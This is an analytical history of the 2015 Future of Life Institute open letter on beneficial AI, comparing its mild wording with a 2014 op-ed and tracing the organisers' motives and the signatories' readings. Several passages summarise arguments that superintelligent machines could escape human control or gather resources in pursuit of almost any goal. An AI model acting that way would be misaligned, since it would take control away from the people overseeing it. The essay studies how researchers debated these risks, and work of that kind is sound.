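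The sceptic's projects mostly extend existing engineering. For example, researchers had already mathematically checked seL4, the core of an operating system, against its specification. Some of the believer's projects run into unsolved problems in logic. A machine that designs its own successor would ideally prove that the successor is trustworthy. But because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot, in any obvious way, show that a very similar system is reliable. The drafters write that it is not yet clear whether anyone can overcome this limit.

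Both people would also fund research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what goal they are pursuing. Russell's example is a robot that sees its owner get out of bed, grind brown things in a noisy machine and then look happy, and concludes that people value coffee in the morning. The sceptic would fund this research to get robots that sell, and the believer would fund it because nobody can write down everything people value.

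Russell told Quanta Magazine that he could not say whether values good enough for a modest machine would also keep a much more intelligent one well behaved. If they would, the sceptic's research would accomplish much of what the believer wants. But if each increase in intelligence exposes new gaps, the values would have to keep improving, and a robot that never cooks the cat would be only weak evidence that a superintelligence would behave well.

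The drafters also argue that people sceptical of human-level AI should still fund a little of the research that believers want. They compare it to home insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, even if unlikely. By the same logic, they argue, the chance of human-level AI only has to be "non-negligible" to justify a modest investment. This is a reasonable argument against spending nothing, but it doesn't support much more than that. Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down, and a policy pays out when they do, whereas nobody knew the odds of human-level AI or whether the research would work.

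Some people did hold roughly the sceptic's position. Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz, second and third on the list of signers, called the risk of losing control of AI "very small and far in the future" in *Rise of Concerns About AI*, though they still wanted people to study it. The University of Georgia's *AI Newsletter* (2015), whose writers found the letter "rather modest", reports a survey that the university's AI institute emailed to students, staff and alumni. It got a little over 70 replies. Only 32% thought AI would ever pose a significant threat to human existence, but 66% thought it worthwhile to fund research into AI's possible negative effects on society. So at least a third supported research without expecting that threat, and at least five of the 11 current and former faculty members did so. The survey was unscientific and the question was not about the letter, but people with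 these views could sign it comfortably.

FLI had to be more specific than the letter when it gave out Musk's money. Communications of the ACM reported that FLI's call for proposals gave priority to research on keeping AI robust and beneficial "even if it comes to greatly supersede current capabilities". Work on near-term problems also qualified if it was likely to be an important first step towards long-term solutions. FLI had added a clause that the letter's signatories had not agreed to, and it settled the meaning of the letter's phrase "robust and beneficial" largely in favour of people who believed AI could become far more capable.

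The grants still went to a fairly mixed set of projects. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) mentions a system that would explain its decisions to people and a project on keeping weapons under human control, both of which a sceptic could easily support. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page also lists AI Impacts, which studies when AI will be able to do almost anything a human can and how to make that transition go well.

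The sentence also doesn't specify who "we" are, a problem that has little to do with superintelligence. "We" might be the owner of a system or everybody affected by it. A dictator's autonomous weapon could do exactly what the dictator wanted without being beneficial, so the letter's gloss is narrower than the phrase it explains. In the interview, Russell calls differences in human values "an intrinsic problem" and suggests that machines might do nothing where people's values conflict, though he adds that this could be difficult.

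### A larger field, and no restrictions

One claim in the letter is bolder than its tone. The signers write that considerations about the benefit of AI "constitute a significant expansion of the field of AI itself". The present tense implies that the change is already under way. On this view, an AI researcher who asks what a system is for, and what it will do to people, is doing AI research rather than commenting on it from outside. The claim appears in the middle of a long sentence that begins with the AAAI panel, and thousands of people in the field signed the letter.

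How bold this is depends on what the expansion involves. It might mean only some new conference sessions and an ethics committee, which AAAI already had, or it might mean changing the way researchers build everything else. Russell clearly wants the larger change. He asks in his slides whether "we" can change the way AI defines itself, and compares people who raise the problem of control to fusion researchers who point out that a reactor needs containment, which is part of their own work. The letter doesn't mention a duty, but by the end of 2015 the drafters had gone further in the AI Magazine version of the Future of Life Institute document, where they call it "the duty of AI researchers" to ensure that AI's impact is beneficial.

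The signers don't ask anyone to stop, slow down or regulate anything. They don't address a government or a company, set a deadline, name a sum of money or promise to do any of the research themselves. Musk signed the letter although he had called for regulation three months earlier. In the research priorities document, the drafters present some policy questions as matters for study, such as whether governments could enforce a ban on autonomous weapons and whether the United States should have a Federal Robotics Commission. One of their suggested criteria for judging a policy is whether it avoids "stifling desirable technology development".

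The signers write that AI systems "must" do what we want, but they don't conclude that nobody should build powerful ones yet. A strict reader might, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that powerful systems will do what we want. They say research should focus "not only on making AI more capable", so they assume that researchers will keep making it more capable. Most people in AI could easily accept this, but it was a concession from anyone who thought that more capable AI might kill everybody.

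## What does the letter leave out?

The signers recommend research on avoiding "potential pitfalls", but they never name one. Tegmark wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that "pitfalls" was the letter's "most alarmist word", and later in the same epilogue he called it the most scary-sounding one that "made it into" the letter. He was right about the word, although the first time he was complaining about news stories illustrated with murderous terminators, so it suited him to make the letter sound tame.

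### The letter's vocabulary

The four paragraphs of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) letter don't contain the words "risk", "danger", "threat", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction". "Control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering, and "long-term" only in the name of the AAAI panel. The most negative nouns are probably "disease" and "poverty", which the signers hope AI will help to end. "Research" appears 13 times, about once every 35 words, and "benefit" and words formed from it appear six times. These counts exclude the title and the summary that FLI's website puts above the text.

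This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2014 op-ed in The Independent doesn't contain "danger", "threat", "safety", "superintelligence" or "extinction" either. It uses "risks" three times, "risk" once in the name of a research centre, and "benefits" three times. Word counts therefore show only a modest difference between the letter and an article whose writers thought AI might be the last event in human history. The op-ed is frightening because of its claims, so comparing claims is a better test than comparing vocabulary.

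The letter doesn't use the word "safety", which is still surprising because Musk used it to announce the letter. According to Latin Post's *Tesla CEO Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Warn of Artificial Intelligence Dangers* (2015), he told 1.44 million Twitter followers that AI developers were calling for "AI safety research". A news report the next day, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015), has "safety", "ethics" and "dangers" in its first sentence, none of which appear in the letter.

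FLI's descriptions stayed closer to the letter's wording. In his notice of 11 January, Galef wrote that the signers wanted research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Galef (2015) used the same vocabulary in *January 2015 Newsletter*, writing that Musk's $10 million would pay for research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity". Tegmark described the letter less carefully in 2017, calling it "safety-research-endorsing".

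It's hard to see why "safety" would have put anyone off. The Future of Life Institute drafters use the word freely in the research priorities document, for cars, software and machine learning. They also quote a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, who thought society would reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". Both signed the letter, and Etzioni was one of Musk's critics.

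The drafters may have avoided "AI safety" as the name of a research field because it already made people think of superintelligence. FLI itself had that association. *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015), a University of Washington news item about two of the signers, describes the institute as trying to lessen "existential risks facing society" and as focusing on human-level AI. The drafters may also have thought that "robust" already covered safety. No organiser seems to have explained the omission, so it is unclear whether it was deliberate.

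### The letter and the 2014 op-ed

Russell and Tegmark helped write both the letter and the op-ed, and they reused some of their own sentences. The letter's passage on AI's "huge" potential benefits is in the op-ed almost word for word.

The wording differs slightly at the end, where the letter leaves out war. The op-ed describes the end of "war, disease, and poverty" as "high on anyone's list", while the letter calls the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable".

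After that the texts diverge. The op-ed continues with its warning about the last event in human history, while the letter goes directly to the need to research how to reap AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". This wording closely resembles the op-ed's final sentence, about improving the chances of "reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks". The letter's second paragraph therefore ends with close versions of two sentences from the op-ed, one from before its warnings and one from after them. It includes nothing from the warnings, which take up three paragraphs and much of a fourth.

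There is no evidence that the op-ed was a first draft of the letter. The letter probably came from the introduction to the research priorities document, which also has "pitfalls", so the drafters may not have chosen the milder phrase specifically for the letter. Still, they were reusing their own sentence and presumably noticed that "risks" had become "potential pitfalls".

The two texts compare as follows on five points.

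| | The 2014 op-ed | The 2015 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stakes | Possibly the "best or worst thing to happen to humanity" | "Huge" benefits, and pitfalls of no stated size |
| Chance of disaster | No probability, but several ways it could happen | No probability and no account of how anything could go wrong |
| Timescale | Near, medium and long term, with a hint of "a few decades" | No dates for AI, though research can begin "today" |
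| Who is at fault | Experts, for doing too little | Nobody |
| What should be done | Everyone should ask what they can do now | Expanded research, with examples attached |

The letter and the op-ed differ less on the chance of disaster than their reputations suggest. The op-ed gives no probability, and it qualifies its warning with "might" and "unless". But the letter doesn't describe any mechanism that could lead to disaster, such as the op-ed's machines that keep improving their own design.

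The op-ed hints at timing through a thought experiment. If a superior alien civilisation sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, the authors ask, would people just reply that they'd leave the lights on? They thought the world was treating AI more or less this way. The letter has no such comparison and calls progress steady, whereas the op-ed calls it rapid. But Galef's notice for FLI, published the same day as the letter, attributes to the signers an argument about "rapid progress in AI".

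The drafters could hardly have put a date for human-level AI in the letter, even if they had wanted to. Tegmark reports a poll of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico, whose median guess was 2055, although some guessed hundreds of years or more. The median is fairly close to the op-ed's "few decades", but a letter that mentioned 2055 would have lost the support of those who guessed much later dates, and probably of some others too. This disagreement is enough to explain the omission, without assuming that the drafters wanted to play down the danger.

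The letter's tone differs most from the op-ed's on the question of fault. The op-ed asks whether the experts are doing everything possible to get the best outcome, and answers "Wrong." The letter also calls for more research, but says that progress has made it "timely", which implies that nobody should have started sooner.

Tegmark's *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015), an essay for the website Edge, gives a friendly justification for this. He argues that it's natural to get a technology working before thinking about its effects on society, just as people learned to make fire before they developed fire extinguishers and fire safety codes. On this view, AI researchers had done nothing wrong by concentrating on making AI work. He could have said the same in the op-ed, but there he and his co-authors accused the experts of neglect.

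The wording on investment changed in a similar way. The op-ed describes an "IT arms race fuelled by unprecedented investments", while the letter calls the loop of success and investment a "virtuous cycle". Both phrases describe money pouring into AI because AI had started to work, but only the op-ed's phrase suggests that anyone might regret it.

The letter is firmer than the op-ed about what to do. The op-ed ends with only a call for "all of us" to ask ourselves what we can do. The letter's signers make a recommendation and attach a list of projects, which FLI had collected over the months between the two texts.

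Tegmark's essay for Edge shows that he had not become less worried in the meantime. He wrote it after the letter's release, since he mentions the coverage, and he repeats the letter's formula about reaping benefits and avoiding pitfalls. But he also writes that thinking machines will be the most important event in human history, and that whether they turn out to be "the best or worst thing ever" depends on how people prepare. He compares humans to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric dam. He was willing to put his name to both the mild and the alarming language within a few weeks at most.

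The essay also weakens the explanation that Hawking or Wilczek supplied the op-ed's alarming phrases and Russell and Tegmark merely agreed to them, since Tegmark at least used nearly the same phrases on his own. The evidence that Russell was willing to use them is weaker, because it depends on his having signed the op-ed and co-written the document from which the letter probably came. Together, the shared authors, the shared sentences and the essay are good evidence that somebody chose the letter's tone, but they don't show why. An article for newspaper readers and a statement for AI researchers to sign would probably sound different whoever wrote them.

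### The warnings in the attached document

Some of the op-ed's long-term concerns also appear in the research priorities document, but in much milder language. In the AI Magazine version's section on long-term control, the Future of Life Institute drafters discuss the idea that a machine pursuing almost any goal would benefit from gathering resources, as Bostrom's paper-clip machine would. They introduce the idea with "It has been argued" and write that such behaviour "could lead to undesired consequences".

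Superintelligence is the last subject in the section, just before the conclusion. The drafters write that past and current projects have identified research on the possibility of superintelligent machines as "potentially valuable" for keeping control of AI in the long term, and they quote two of those projects at length. The drafters themselves don't argue that such machines are likely or dangerous.

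The first quotation, from the AAAI panel of 2008–09, reports "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", then gives the panellists' view that more research would still be worthwhile. The second, from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, describes a concern that people could lose control to superintelligences that don't act as humans wish, and that such systems "would threaten humanity". This is followed by questions about whether "such dystopic outcomes" are possible, how they might arise, and what research would help.

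Horvitz had set up both projects, although he considered the risk of losing control of AI very small. The document's most alarming passage therefore comes from a project led by one of the field's most respected sceptics, and much of the passage is questions. The drafters could have quoted Bostrom, whose book they cite several times, but they name him only once in the main text, for his review of ways to specify a machine's goals indirectly. An AI researcher who had no patience with philosophers or with Musk would have found Horvitz, a former president of AAAI, harder to dismiss.

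The drafters softened one quotation in the opposite direction. They quoted the AAAI panel with an ellipsis after "intelligence explosion" and left out two of its points. The panel had also been sceptical about a large-scale loss of control, which was the subject the drafters were discussing, and had advised scientists to reassure the public. As quoted, the panel sounds a little more open to the worry than it did in 2009. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter quotation, but the cut helped the people who were worried.

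The letter's signers endorse the research document only as a source of examples, and the drafters recommend its long-term research only if the chance of human-level AI is "non-negligible". In the passage on superintelligence, the drafters report what other people thought was worth studying and add that new work could "extend or critique" what MIRI and similar groups had begun. A person who thought superintelligence was nonsense could sign the letter, regard that passage as a poor example, and even apply for money to criticise MIRI.

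The Future of Life Institute document carries a disclaimer that its examples "should by no means be construed as an exhaustive list". The disclaimer was already there when Oxford listed the document on 23 January 2015. It reassures researchers whose favourite topic is missing, but those who object to a listed topic can rely only on the letter's word "examples".

FLI later used the signatures to support more than this. Future of Life Institute's *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites*, a reply to critics, says that thousands of AI researchers have endorsed the "beneficial-AI agenda" in two open letters, the second about autonomous weapons. That is fair if the agenda means research on making AI beneficial. But the same passage also cites Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener as having seen that "super-human AI systems could be problematic for humanity", and signing the 2015 letter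 did not mean agreeing with that.

Putting the contested claims in the attachment kept them separate from the signatures, but the placement is weak evidence that the drafters intended this. Nearly everything specific is in the attachment, including lawsuits over self-driving cars and a mathematically checked operating system, and a document of a dozen pages can hold more detail than a letter of 450 words. The cautious way the drafters introduce superintelligence is better evidence of intent, since they had plenty of room to say more.

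### Were the omissions deliberate?

No organiser seems to have said outright that the drafters kept a particular word or claim out of the letter. Tegmark comes closest. He writes that there was "no way" the participants in Puerto Rico could have adopted the AI principles that FLI drew up two years later, which mention both superintelligence and existential risk. He then says that the scariest word that "made it into" the letter was "pitfalls". This implies that the organisers knew roughly how much the participants would accept. "Made it into" might also mean that somebody proposed scarier words, but people often use the phrase loosely. Tegmark was also telling a story about how far the field had come, which is more striking if the starting point was timid.

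Comparing the letter with the op-ed provides the evidence on three differences: the missing warning about the last event in history, the missing criticism of experts, and the use of "pitfalls" instead of "risks". The evidence is fairly strong for all three, because Russell and Tegmark had published the alternative wording only eight months before. The reason for leaving out the word "war" is unknown. The drafters ask in the document whether autonomous weapons might make countries less reluctant to fight, so they may have felt awkward promising that AI would end war, or someone may just have thought the promise implausible.

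A simpler explanation for the whole pattern is that a short letter recommending research did not need frightening words. It was not a warning to the public, and people who ask for more research commonly describe what they hope to achieve. The drafters may not have meant "pitfalls" as a euphemism. In a passage on policy, they write of "novel pitfalls to be avoided" and then, in the same sentence, of minimising "risks", as if the words meant the same thing. Tegmark also uses "avoiding pitfalls" in his book when he describes giving career advice to MIT students.

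Unlike caution about superintelligence, this explanation also accounts for why the letter doesn't mention unemployment, privacy or autonomous weapons. The document covers all three, and few AI researchers would have denied that they were real problems. If the drafters had only wanted to avoid the contested long-term claims, they could have listed these nearer-term problems. Perhaps they saw that any list would cause trouble, because people worried about superintelligence would have noticed if it left out their concern. But it's at least as likely that they thought a letter about research didn't need a list of harms.

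The explanation fits the op-ed less well, because the op-ed was also an appeal for research. The University of Cambridge (2014) introduced it as "a call for more research on the possible risks of Artificial Intelligence". So Russell and Tegmark had already asked for much the same thing and had used the word "risks". Brevity can't explain the change either, since "potential pitfalls" is longer. Even a polite letter in favour of research on preventing a danger would probably name the danger.

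The letter's purpose probably explains why it is short, positive and free of examples, but not why it uses no word stronger than "pitfalls" for the dangers of AI. Two of its authors had recently described those dangers as possibly the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

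## Why did the organisers choose mild wording?

The organisers gave several reasons for presenting AI safety gently, but hardly any concern the letter's wording. Most are about the Puerto Rico meeting, the ban on journalists or the institute's name, and most come from Max Tegmark, who wrote them down two years later. It's reasonable to infer that they also apply to the letter, because the same few people produced it for much the same purpose. Everything dated 2017 in the table is a recollection.

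| Reason | Who gave it | When | What it explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show that AI researchers are responsible people | Viktoriya Krakovna | January 2015, the week of the letter's release | The letter |
| To move from worrying to working | Tegmark | 2017, with similar remarks in early 2015 | The meeting |
| To build consensus on common ground | Tegmark | 2017 | The meeting and the ban on journalists |
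| To make researchers comfortable with the subject | Tegmark | 2017 | The meeting |
| To avoid feeding the press provocative quotations | Tegmark | 2017 | The ban on journalists |
| To sound positive | Meia Chita-Tegmark | Early 2014, as Tegmark recalled in 2017 | The institute's name |

### Showing that AI researchers were responsible

Krakovna seems to be the only FLI founder who explained the letter's purpose in the week it came out. She told Popular Science that FLI wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people" trying to build beneficial machines.

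On this account, the letter was partly a statement about the people who signed it. Signing it would make a researcher look conscientious, whereas signing something like the 2014 op-ed, which complained that experts were doing too little, would have been closer to admitting fault. A list of ways AI might kill everybody would also have been unlikely to reassure the public about the people building it.

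Krakovna's statement is good evidence because she made it within days. But she was alarmed at the time by news coverage that focused almost entirely on superintelligence, so she had a reason to stress the reassuring side. Bart Selman gave the same magazine a different explanation, that the aim was to calm the press, so the organisers may never have settled on one purpose.

The magazine's reporter, who had spoken to both of them, also called the letter's language "intentionally optimistic". The reporter doesn't attribute this description to anyone, but it is the closest any source from January 2015 comes to reporting that someone chose the tone.

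Russell and Tegmark took the idea further that December, in the Future of Life Institute's reply to a think tank whose president, Robert Atkinson, had written of "Luddite-induced paranoia" about AI. They wrote that the aim was not to slow AI research down but "to ensure its continuation". They argued that a few failures of control, like the stock market's "Flash Crash", could reduce public confidence and slow the whole field, so even a researcher who cared only about the future of AI research would have a reason to support work on safety. Eric Horvitz had worried in 2014 that public anxiety would lead to a slowdown, and their argument makes that worry a reason to do safety research. Russell and Tegmark made the argument eleven months after the letter, so they may not have had it in mind during drafting, but it fits the letter, whose signers ask nobody to slow down.

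### From worrying to working

Tegmark writes that FLI wanted to shift the conversation about AI safety "from worrying to working". There is evidence that the organisers already thought this way in 2015, though the phrase sounds like a slogan polished afterwards. Tegmark begins his essay for Edge, written within weeks of the meeting, by saying that he is more interested in what we do about AI than in what we think about it.

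The programme in San Juan was similar. McMillan remarked on the conference's "optimistic title", which referred to opportunities as well as challenges. Guests at the session on an intelligence explosion discussed whether machines might escape human control, but even that session's description on the Future of Life Institute conference page included a practical question: "What can we do now to maximize the probability of a positive outcome?" The session on jobs had a question of the same form.

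The phrase "potential pitfalls" let people sign the letter without first deciding how worried to be about AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand and someone who puts it at one in two may both want more research on how to specify a machine's goals. If the letter had called the danger grave, they would have had to decide whether they agreed with that before they could endorse the research.

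Changing the question isn't quite neutral, though. In April 2015, a Future of Life Institute (2015) post about a discussion on the radio programme *Science Friday* welcomed how quickly the public had moved from "Are these concerns legitimate?" to "How should we handle these legitimate concerns?" Asking the second question takes for granted that the concerns are legitimate. Someone who thought they were not, as Rodney Brooks largely did, would reasonably feel that the organisers had declared the argument over without winning it. One of the programme's guests did use the letter's terms, describing "challenging concerns about potential pitfalls" while remaining "largely optimistic" about machine intelligence.

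According to Tegmark, FLI also hoped that agreement on a list of useful projects would encourage people to start them, and might even persuade someone to fund them. Government funding agencies had given the subject essentially nothing. A funder considering an unfamiliar kind of research would care more about whether respected people in the field thought it was worth doing than about how frightened they were.

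### Common ground, and company

Tegmark also recalls wanting to build consensus "by highlighting the common ground", so that people with very different opinions could get along and understand one another. Nate Soares, who was running MIRI by the summer of 2015, wrote in MIRI's review of the year that he arrived expecting to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were a serious risk. Instead, people quickly agreed that there were many challenges ahead and wanted to work on them together. Soares was delighted, although this was a much weaker agreement than sharing his view of superintelligence.

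Oren Etzioni signed the letter but continued to object to the alarm about AI. Less than three weeks after its release, at AAAI's annual conference in Texas, he said that AI "will empower us not exterminate us". He also said that taking some of the warnings "literally and seriously" could set AI back, according to CIO's *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015).

Etzioni told the news site Inverse that he thought Nick Bostrom was building a serious research centre, and that investigating the long-term questions had merit if people did it in rational terms and on rational timescales. But he could not understand why Musk, who invested heavily in AI, would use "literally religious imagery to attack and impugn the field". Bostrom also told the site that too much negativity was bad for the field.

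So at least one prominent signatory could accept research into long-term risks and still resent the way Musk talked about them. A letter that avoided Musk's imagery had some chance of getting both men to sign, and both did. The purpose of *consensus wording* is to let people who disagree about a question sign the same text.

Researchers also had to feel comfortable discussing the subject. Tegmark writes that many began to feel comfortable once they realised that they belonged to "a growing community of peers". He presents this as something that happened at the meeting, though making the research mainstream had been one of the meeting's main goals.

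The likely explanation is that many researchers privately thought the control of very capable machines was worth studying, but believed their colleagues would laugh at them for saying so. Nobody brought it up, and each took the others' silence as confirmation. Putting such people in a room together can end this without changing anyone's opinion about AI. An incident in Tegmark's Edge essay fits this explanation. When somebody at the conference mentioned the claim that people who worry about AI don't understand how computers work, the AI researchers there "laughed hard".

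Conn (2015) gives a slightly different account in *2015*, FLI's review of its first full year. She writes that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about AI safety before the conference. If so, the meeting interested people who had barely considered the subject, as well as revealing a concern that others had been hiding. Both accounts could be true of different guests. However, all the guests had accepted an invitation to spend a weekend on the future of AI, so they were probably more open to the subject than their colleagues.

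### The press, and a positive name

FLI kept journalists out of the meeting after reporters reduced an hour of Musk's remarks at MIT to one phrase about a demon. Tegmark objected to such coverage partly because he thought that printing only the most provocative quotations, without context, made people in the field who held different views angry with one another.

If the same worry affected the letter, the reasoning would be roughly that reporters would put its most frightening phrase in the headline and associate everyone who signed with it. A researcher deciding whether to sign would have to consider how each sentence would look on its own above her name, even if she agreed with all of them in context, so the safest text would have no frightening phrases.

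Tegmark doesn't say that FLI drafted the letter this way, but in the Edge essay he invites readers to look at the letter and wonder how the media could call it "apocalyptic" within a day. He evidently believed that nothing in the text justified the word.

The organisers' preference for positive language predates the letter. According to Tegmark, he and Chita-Tegmark were planning a nonprofit during his book tour in January 2014, and she insisted on a name as different as possible from "Doom & Gloom Institute" or "Let's-Worry-about-the-Future Institute". Bostrom's group was already using the name Future of Humanity Institute, so they chose Future of Life, which they also liked because it was more inclusive.

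The letter's wording was mild mainly because AI researchers had to sign it. FLI's preference for a cheerful name doesn't explain the tone very well, because the institute used frightening language elsewhere. Its first project, a few months after Chita-Tegmark ruled out doom and gloom, was the 2014 op-ed, which was far from cheerful. At the end of 2015, Conn quoted FLI's slogan as saying that technology gives life the potential to flourish as never before "or to self-destruct".

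Tegmark seems to believe in positive visions for their own sake. In a podcast interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution ...* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), he describes asking students who want career advice what future they are excited about. He says a student who could only list ways she might die, such as getting cancer or being hit by a bus, would end up "a paranoid hypochondriac" without improving her odds. He thinks society makes the same mistake when it imagines only dystopias. If he already thought this in 2014, the letter's emphasis on benefits was not just a tactic for winning over sceptics.

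His memory of these years is not perfect. He told Wiblin that on 1 January 2015 he resolved to stop complaining about things unless he did something about them, and that this led him to work on starting FLI and to hold the Puerto Rico conference. His book dates the resolution to 2014, which must be right, because the conference began on 2 January 2015 and FLI was already several months old by then. The two accounts agree on the main point, that he had been complaining that AI safety needed to be more mainstream and decided to do something about it.

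### Why the names mattered

FLI and its allies introduced the letter by saying who had signed it. Galef called his notice "AI Leaders Sign Open Letter" and began it with "Top AI researchers from industry and academia". The notice from CSER, which helped to organise the meeting, starts its list of signatories with Russell and Horvitz, along with the president of AAAI and the founders of two AI companies. Bostrom and other researchers known for their concern about AI risk come later. Hawking and Musk, by far the most famous people on the list, appear near the end as advisers to CSER, although many newspapers put them first.

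The order makes sense if the aim was to answer critics who said that people who worried about AI didn't know what they were talking about. That charge was at least plausible against a physicist or a car manufacturer. Tegmark writes that the letter made it harder to sustain, because anyone who repeated it was now accusing "a who's who of leading AI researchers" of ignorance. Russell and Tegmark used the same argument against Atkinson in December, when they called it bizarre to describe supporters of beneficial AI as "AI detractors" after thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the idea.

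Relying on signatories' names is an argument from authority, and it supports only what the signatories agreed to. Tom Dietterich and Horvitz, for example, signed even though they thought the risk of losing control of AI was very small. Their names were good evidence that the research was respectable, but not that the danger was large. Milder wording attracts more eminent signatories, but each name then proves less. It is probably still a good choice if the main obstacle is that people think the whole subject is for cranks, as the organisers believed. It is a worse choice if people accept the research but don't think it's urgent.

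Signatures may also attract more signatures. A researcher who would be embarrassed to sign alone might sign below Russell's name, and her signature might reassure someone more cautious. But this process can stop early.

Suppose ten researchers are considering a letter. Researcher 1 will sign regardless of what the others do, researcher 2 will sign once one other person has, researcher 3 once two others have, and so on up to researcher 10, who needs nine. If all ten find the text acceptable, they all sign. Now suppose the drafters add a sentence about human extinction that only researcher 3 rejects. Researchers 1 and 2 still sign, but researcher 4 needs three signatures and sees only two, so neither she nor anyone after her signs. The letter loses eight signatures because one person objected. If only researcher 10 had objected, it would have lost one.

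On this model, a drafter should worry more about who dislikes a sentence than about how many people do. The leading researchers whom others look to for reassurance have close to a veto, so it would be rational to remove a sentence that nearly everybody accepts if somebody like Horvitz rejects it.

But the organisers could easily repair the chain by finding one more person who will sign regardless. Researcher 4 would then see three names after all, and the letter with the alarming sentence would end up with ten signatures, the same number as the mild one. The stronger text might even attract that person, since some people won't bother to sign something bland. The example is unrealistic because it treats all signatures as equal and gives each person a precise threshold. It explains why careful organisers might have been nervous about a single sentence, but it can't show that their worry was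 justified.

Tegmark did reason like this about invitations to the meeting, seeking a critical mass of guests who would attract the rest. FLI also cared about the value of the list, since he writes that the volunteers checked signatures partly "to protect our credibility". But he doesn't describe a chain of signatures or name anyone whose refusal he feared.

No organiser seems to have said that stronger wording would have lost signatures, though that is a fairly natural inference. Tegmark's closest remark is that the Puerto Rico participants could not have adopted FLI's 2017 principles, but he was writing in hindsight, and the principles are much longer and more specific than the letter.

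Tegmark says that when FLI chose its later principles, it kept only those that at least 90 per cent of the people at its 2017 conference supported. It dropped some popular ones at the last minute, including some of his own favourites. He says this made most participants comfortable endorsing the whole list. So by 2017 the organisers were openly giving up content they liked to gain wider support. They may well have done the same in 2015, but without a survey they would have had to guess what people would support.

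### Musk's objection

Musk, who was about to fund the research programme, objected to this approach in a phone call with Tegmark on 27 December 2014. By Tegmark's account, he feared that the programme would create a false sense of security and let reckless researchers "forge ahead while paying lip service to safety".

Musk was objecting to the programme, and there is no sign that he objected to the letter, which he signed. But his point applies at least as well to the letter, because its signers recommend research that other people may do. A laboratory whose whole staff signed could have kept working as before, and could have pointed to the signatures if anyone asked whether it took safety seriously. The letter's mild wording made this easier, because a public statement that AI might end humanity would at least have raised the question of why the laboratory was still building it.

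Tegmark replied that making the subject mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on safety would have huge benefits. Musk then emailed that the documents looked fine and offered the money.

Tegmark's reply doesn't really refute Musk's objection. He appears to have argued only that the gains would be worth it, not that nobody would give mere lip service to safety. Whether the gains would be worth it depends on what was missing. If researchers lacked methods for making AI systems safe, a larger field might find some, and even a reckless company might adopt them if they were cheap and improved its products. More research would help much less if companies were unwilling to hold back a system that nobody could yet make safe, and Musk's worry would then be harder to dismiss. Musk was convinced enough to pay, but only Tegmark has described the call, so it's hard to know which part of the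 argument persuaded him.

Soares, by contrast, wrote in July 2015 that Musk donated because he was impressed by how quickly AI researchers were turning to the problem. In that case, the consensus in San Juan would have helped bring about the gift. Tegmark's account is more convincing on the timing, because he gives a date for the call and quotes the email, both from before the guests arrived. The meeting may still have reassured Musk that he had made the right decision.

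Neither Tegmark's reply nor the letter dealt with competition between companies, which would give even careful researchers a reason to press ahead. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023), Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's founders, recalled the mood in Puerto Rico as positive and collegial. "What there wasn't then was giant companies competing with one another," he said. According to the article, the documents from 2015 contain no concern that self-interested technology companies would dominate the field. Going by Aguirre's recollection, this probably didn't occur to anyone, though a warning about it might have been awkward to write with Google's director of research and the three founders of DeepMind on the conference's organising committee.

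## How did signatories and the press read the letter?

Bart Selman, who contributed to the letter, thought its purpose was to calm people down. The week it was released, he told Popular Science that the popular press always went for the "really extreme angle" of AI taking over, and that he and his colleagues were trying to show reporters it was "not that big of a worry for us". The magazine's summary of his view is harsher, saying that journalists were instilling "hysteria" and the letter was supposed to tamp it down. The reporter may well have chosen that word himself, since he was furious with other journalists throughout the article.

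Selman did worry about a system that achieves a high-level goal in a way nobody anticipated. This is closer to Bostrom's paper-clip machine than Selman's tone suggests, and the main difference is how capable the system is. He thought "a few people" should work on superintelligence, and that they would first have to define the problem. He compared them to theoretical physicists calculating the effects of a cosmic cataclysm. He doubted that extra computing power would cause an explosion in ability, because many problems get exponentially harder as they grow. If the work doubles with each added variable, for example, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables.

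### Other signatories' explanations

Cecilia Tilli, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, found a much stronger warning in the same four paragraphs. In *Striking the Balance on Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Slate, Tilli (2015) divides the letter into three claims, the last of which is that AI could greatly help humanity but "can also be extremely damaging". The letter contains no warning of extreme damage. She also describes the field's aim as building systems that act "at (or above) human level", a standard the letter doesn't mention, and calls progress fast as well as steady. Her reading is reasonable, because anyone who reads "potential pitfalls" has to imagine how serious they are, and Tilli imagined something worse than the faulty software Selman had in mind.

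Her colleague Anders Sandberg came closest to explaining how both of them could sign. In *Artificial intelligence*, a commentary from 22 January, Sandberg (2015) admitted that calling for beneficial AI might seem odd, since nobody in their right mind would want the opposite. He answered that researchers usually judge a system by how well it performs a task, not by its effects on the world. A good translation program makes translations cheaper, but it may also put translators out of work or give people faulty translations to rely on. Sandberg thought the most serious risks would come from very smart systems further in the future, and that people should start early on keeping them safe. But he accepted that others might sign for different reasons, writing that the letter "makes sense even if one doesn't worry about superintelligence or existential risk".

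Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Australia, was another early signatory. In *Artificial Intelligence should benefit society, not create threats*, Walsh (2015) presented the letter as a response to the fears of Hawking and Musk, but thought AI that could threaten society was "likely still some way off". He joked that for the last 30 or 40 years AI researchers had been predicting it would take another 30 or 40 years, and said he would give the same answer. He wanted more attention paid to autonomous weapons and jobs.

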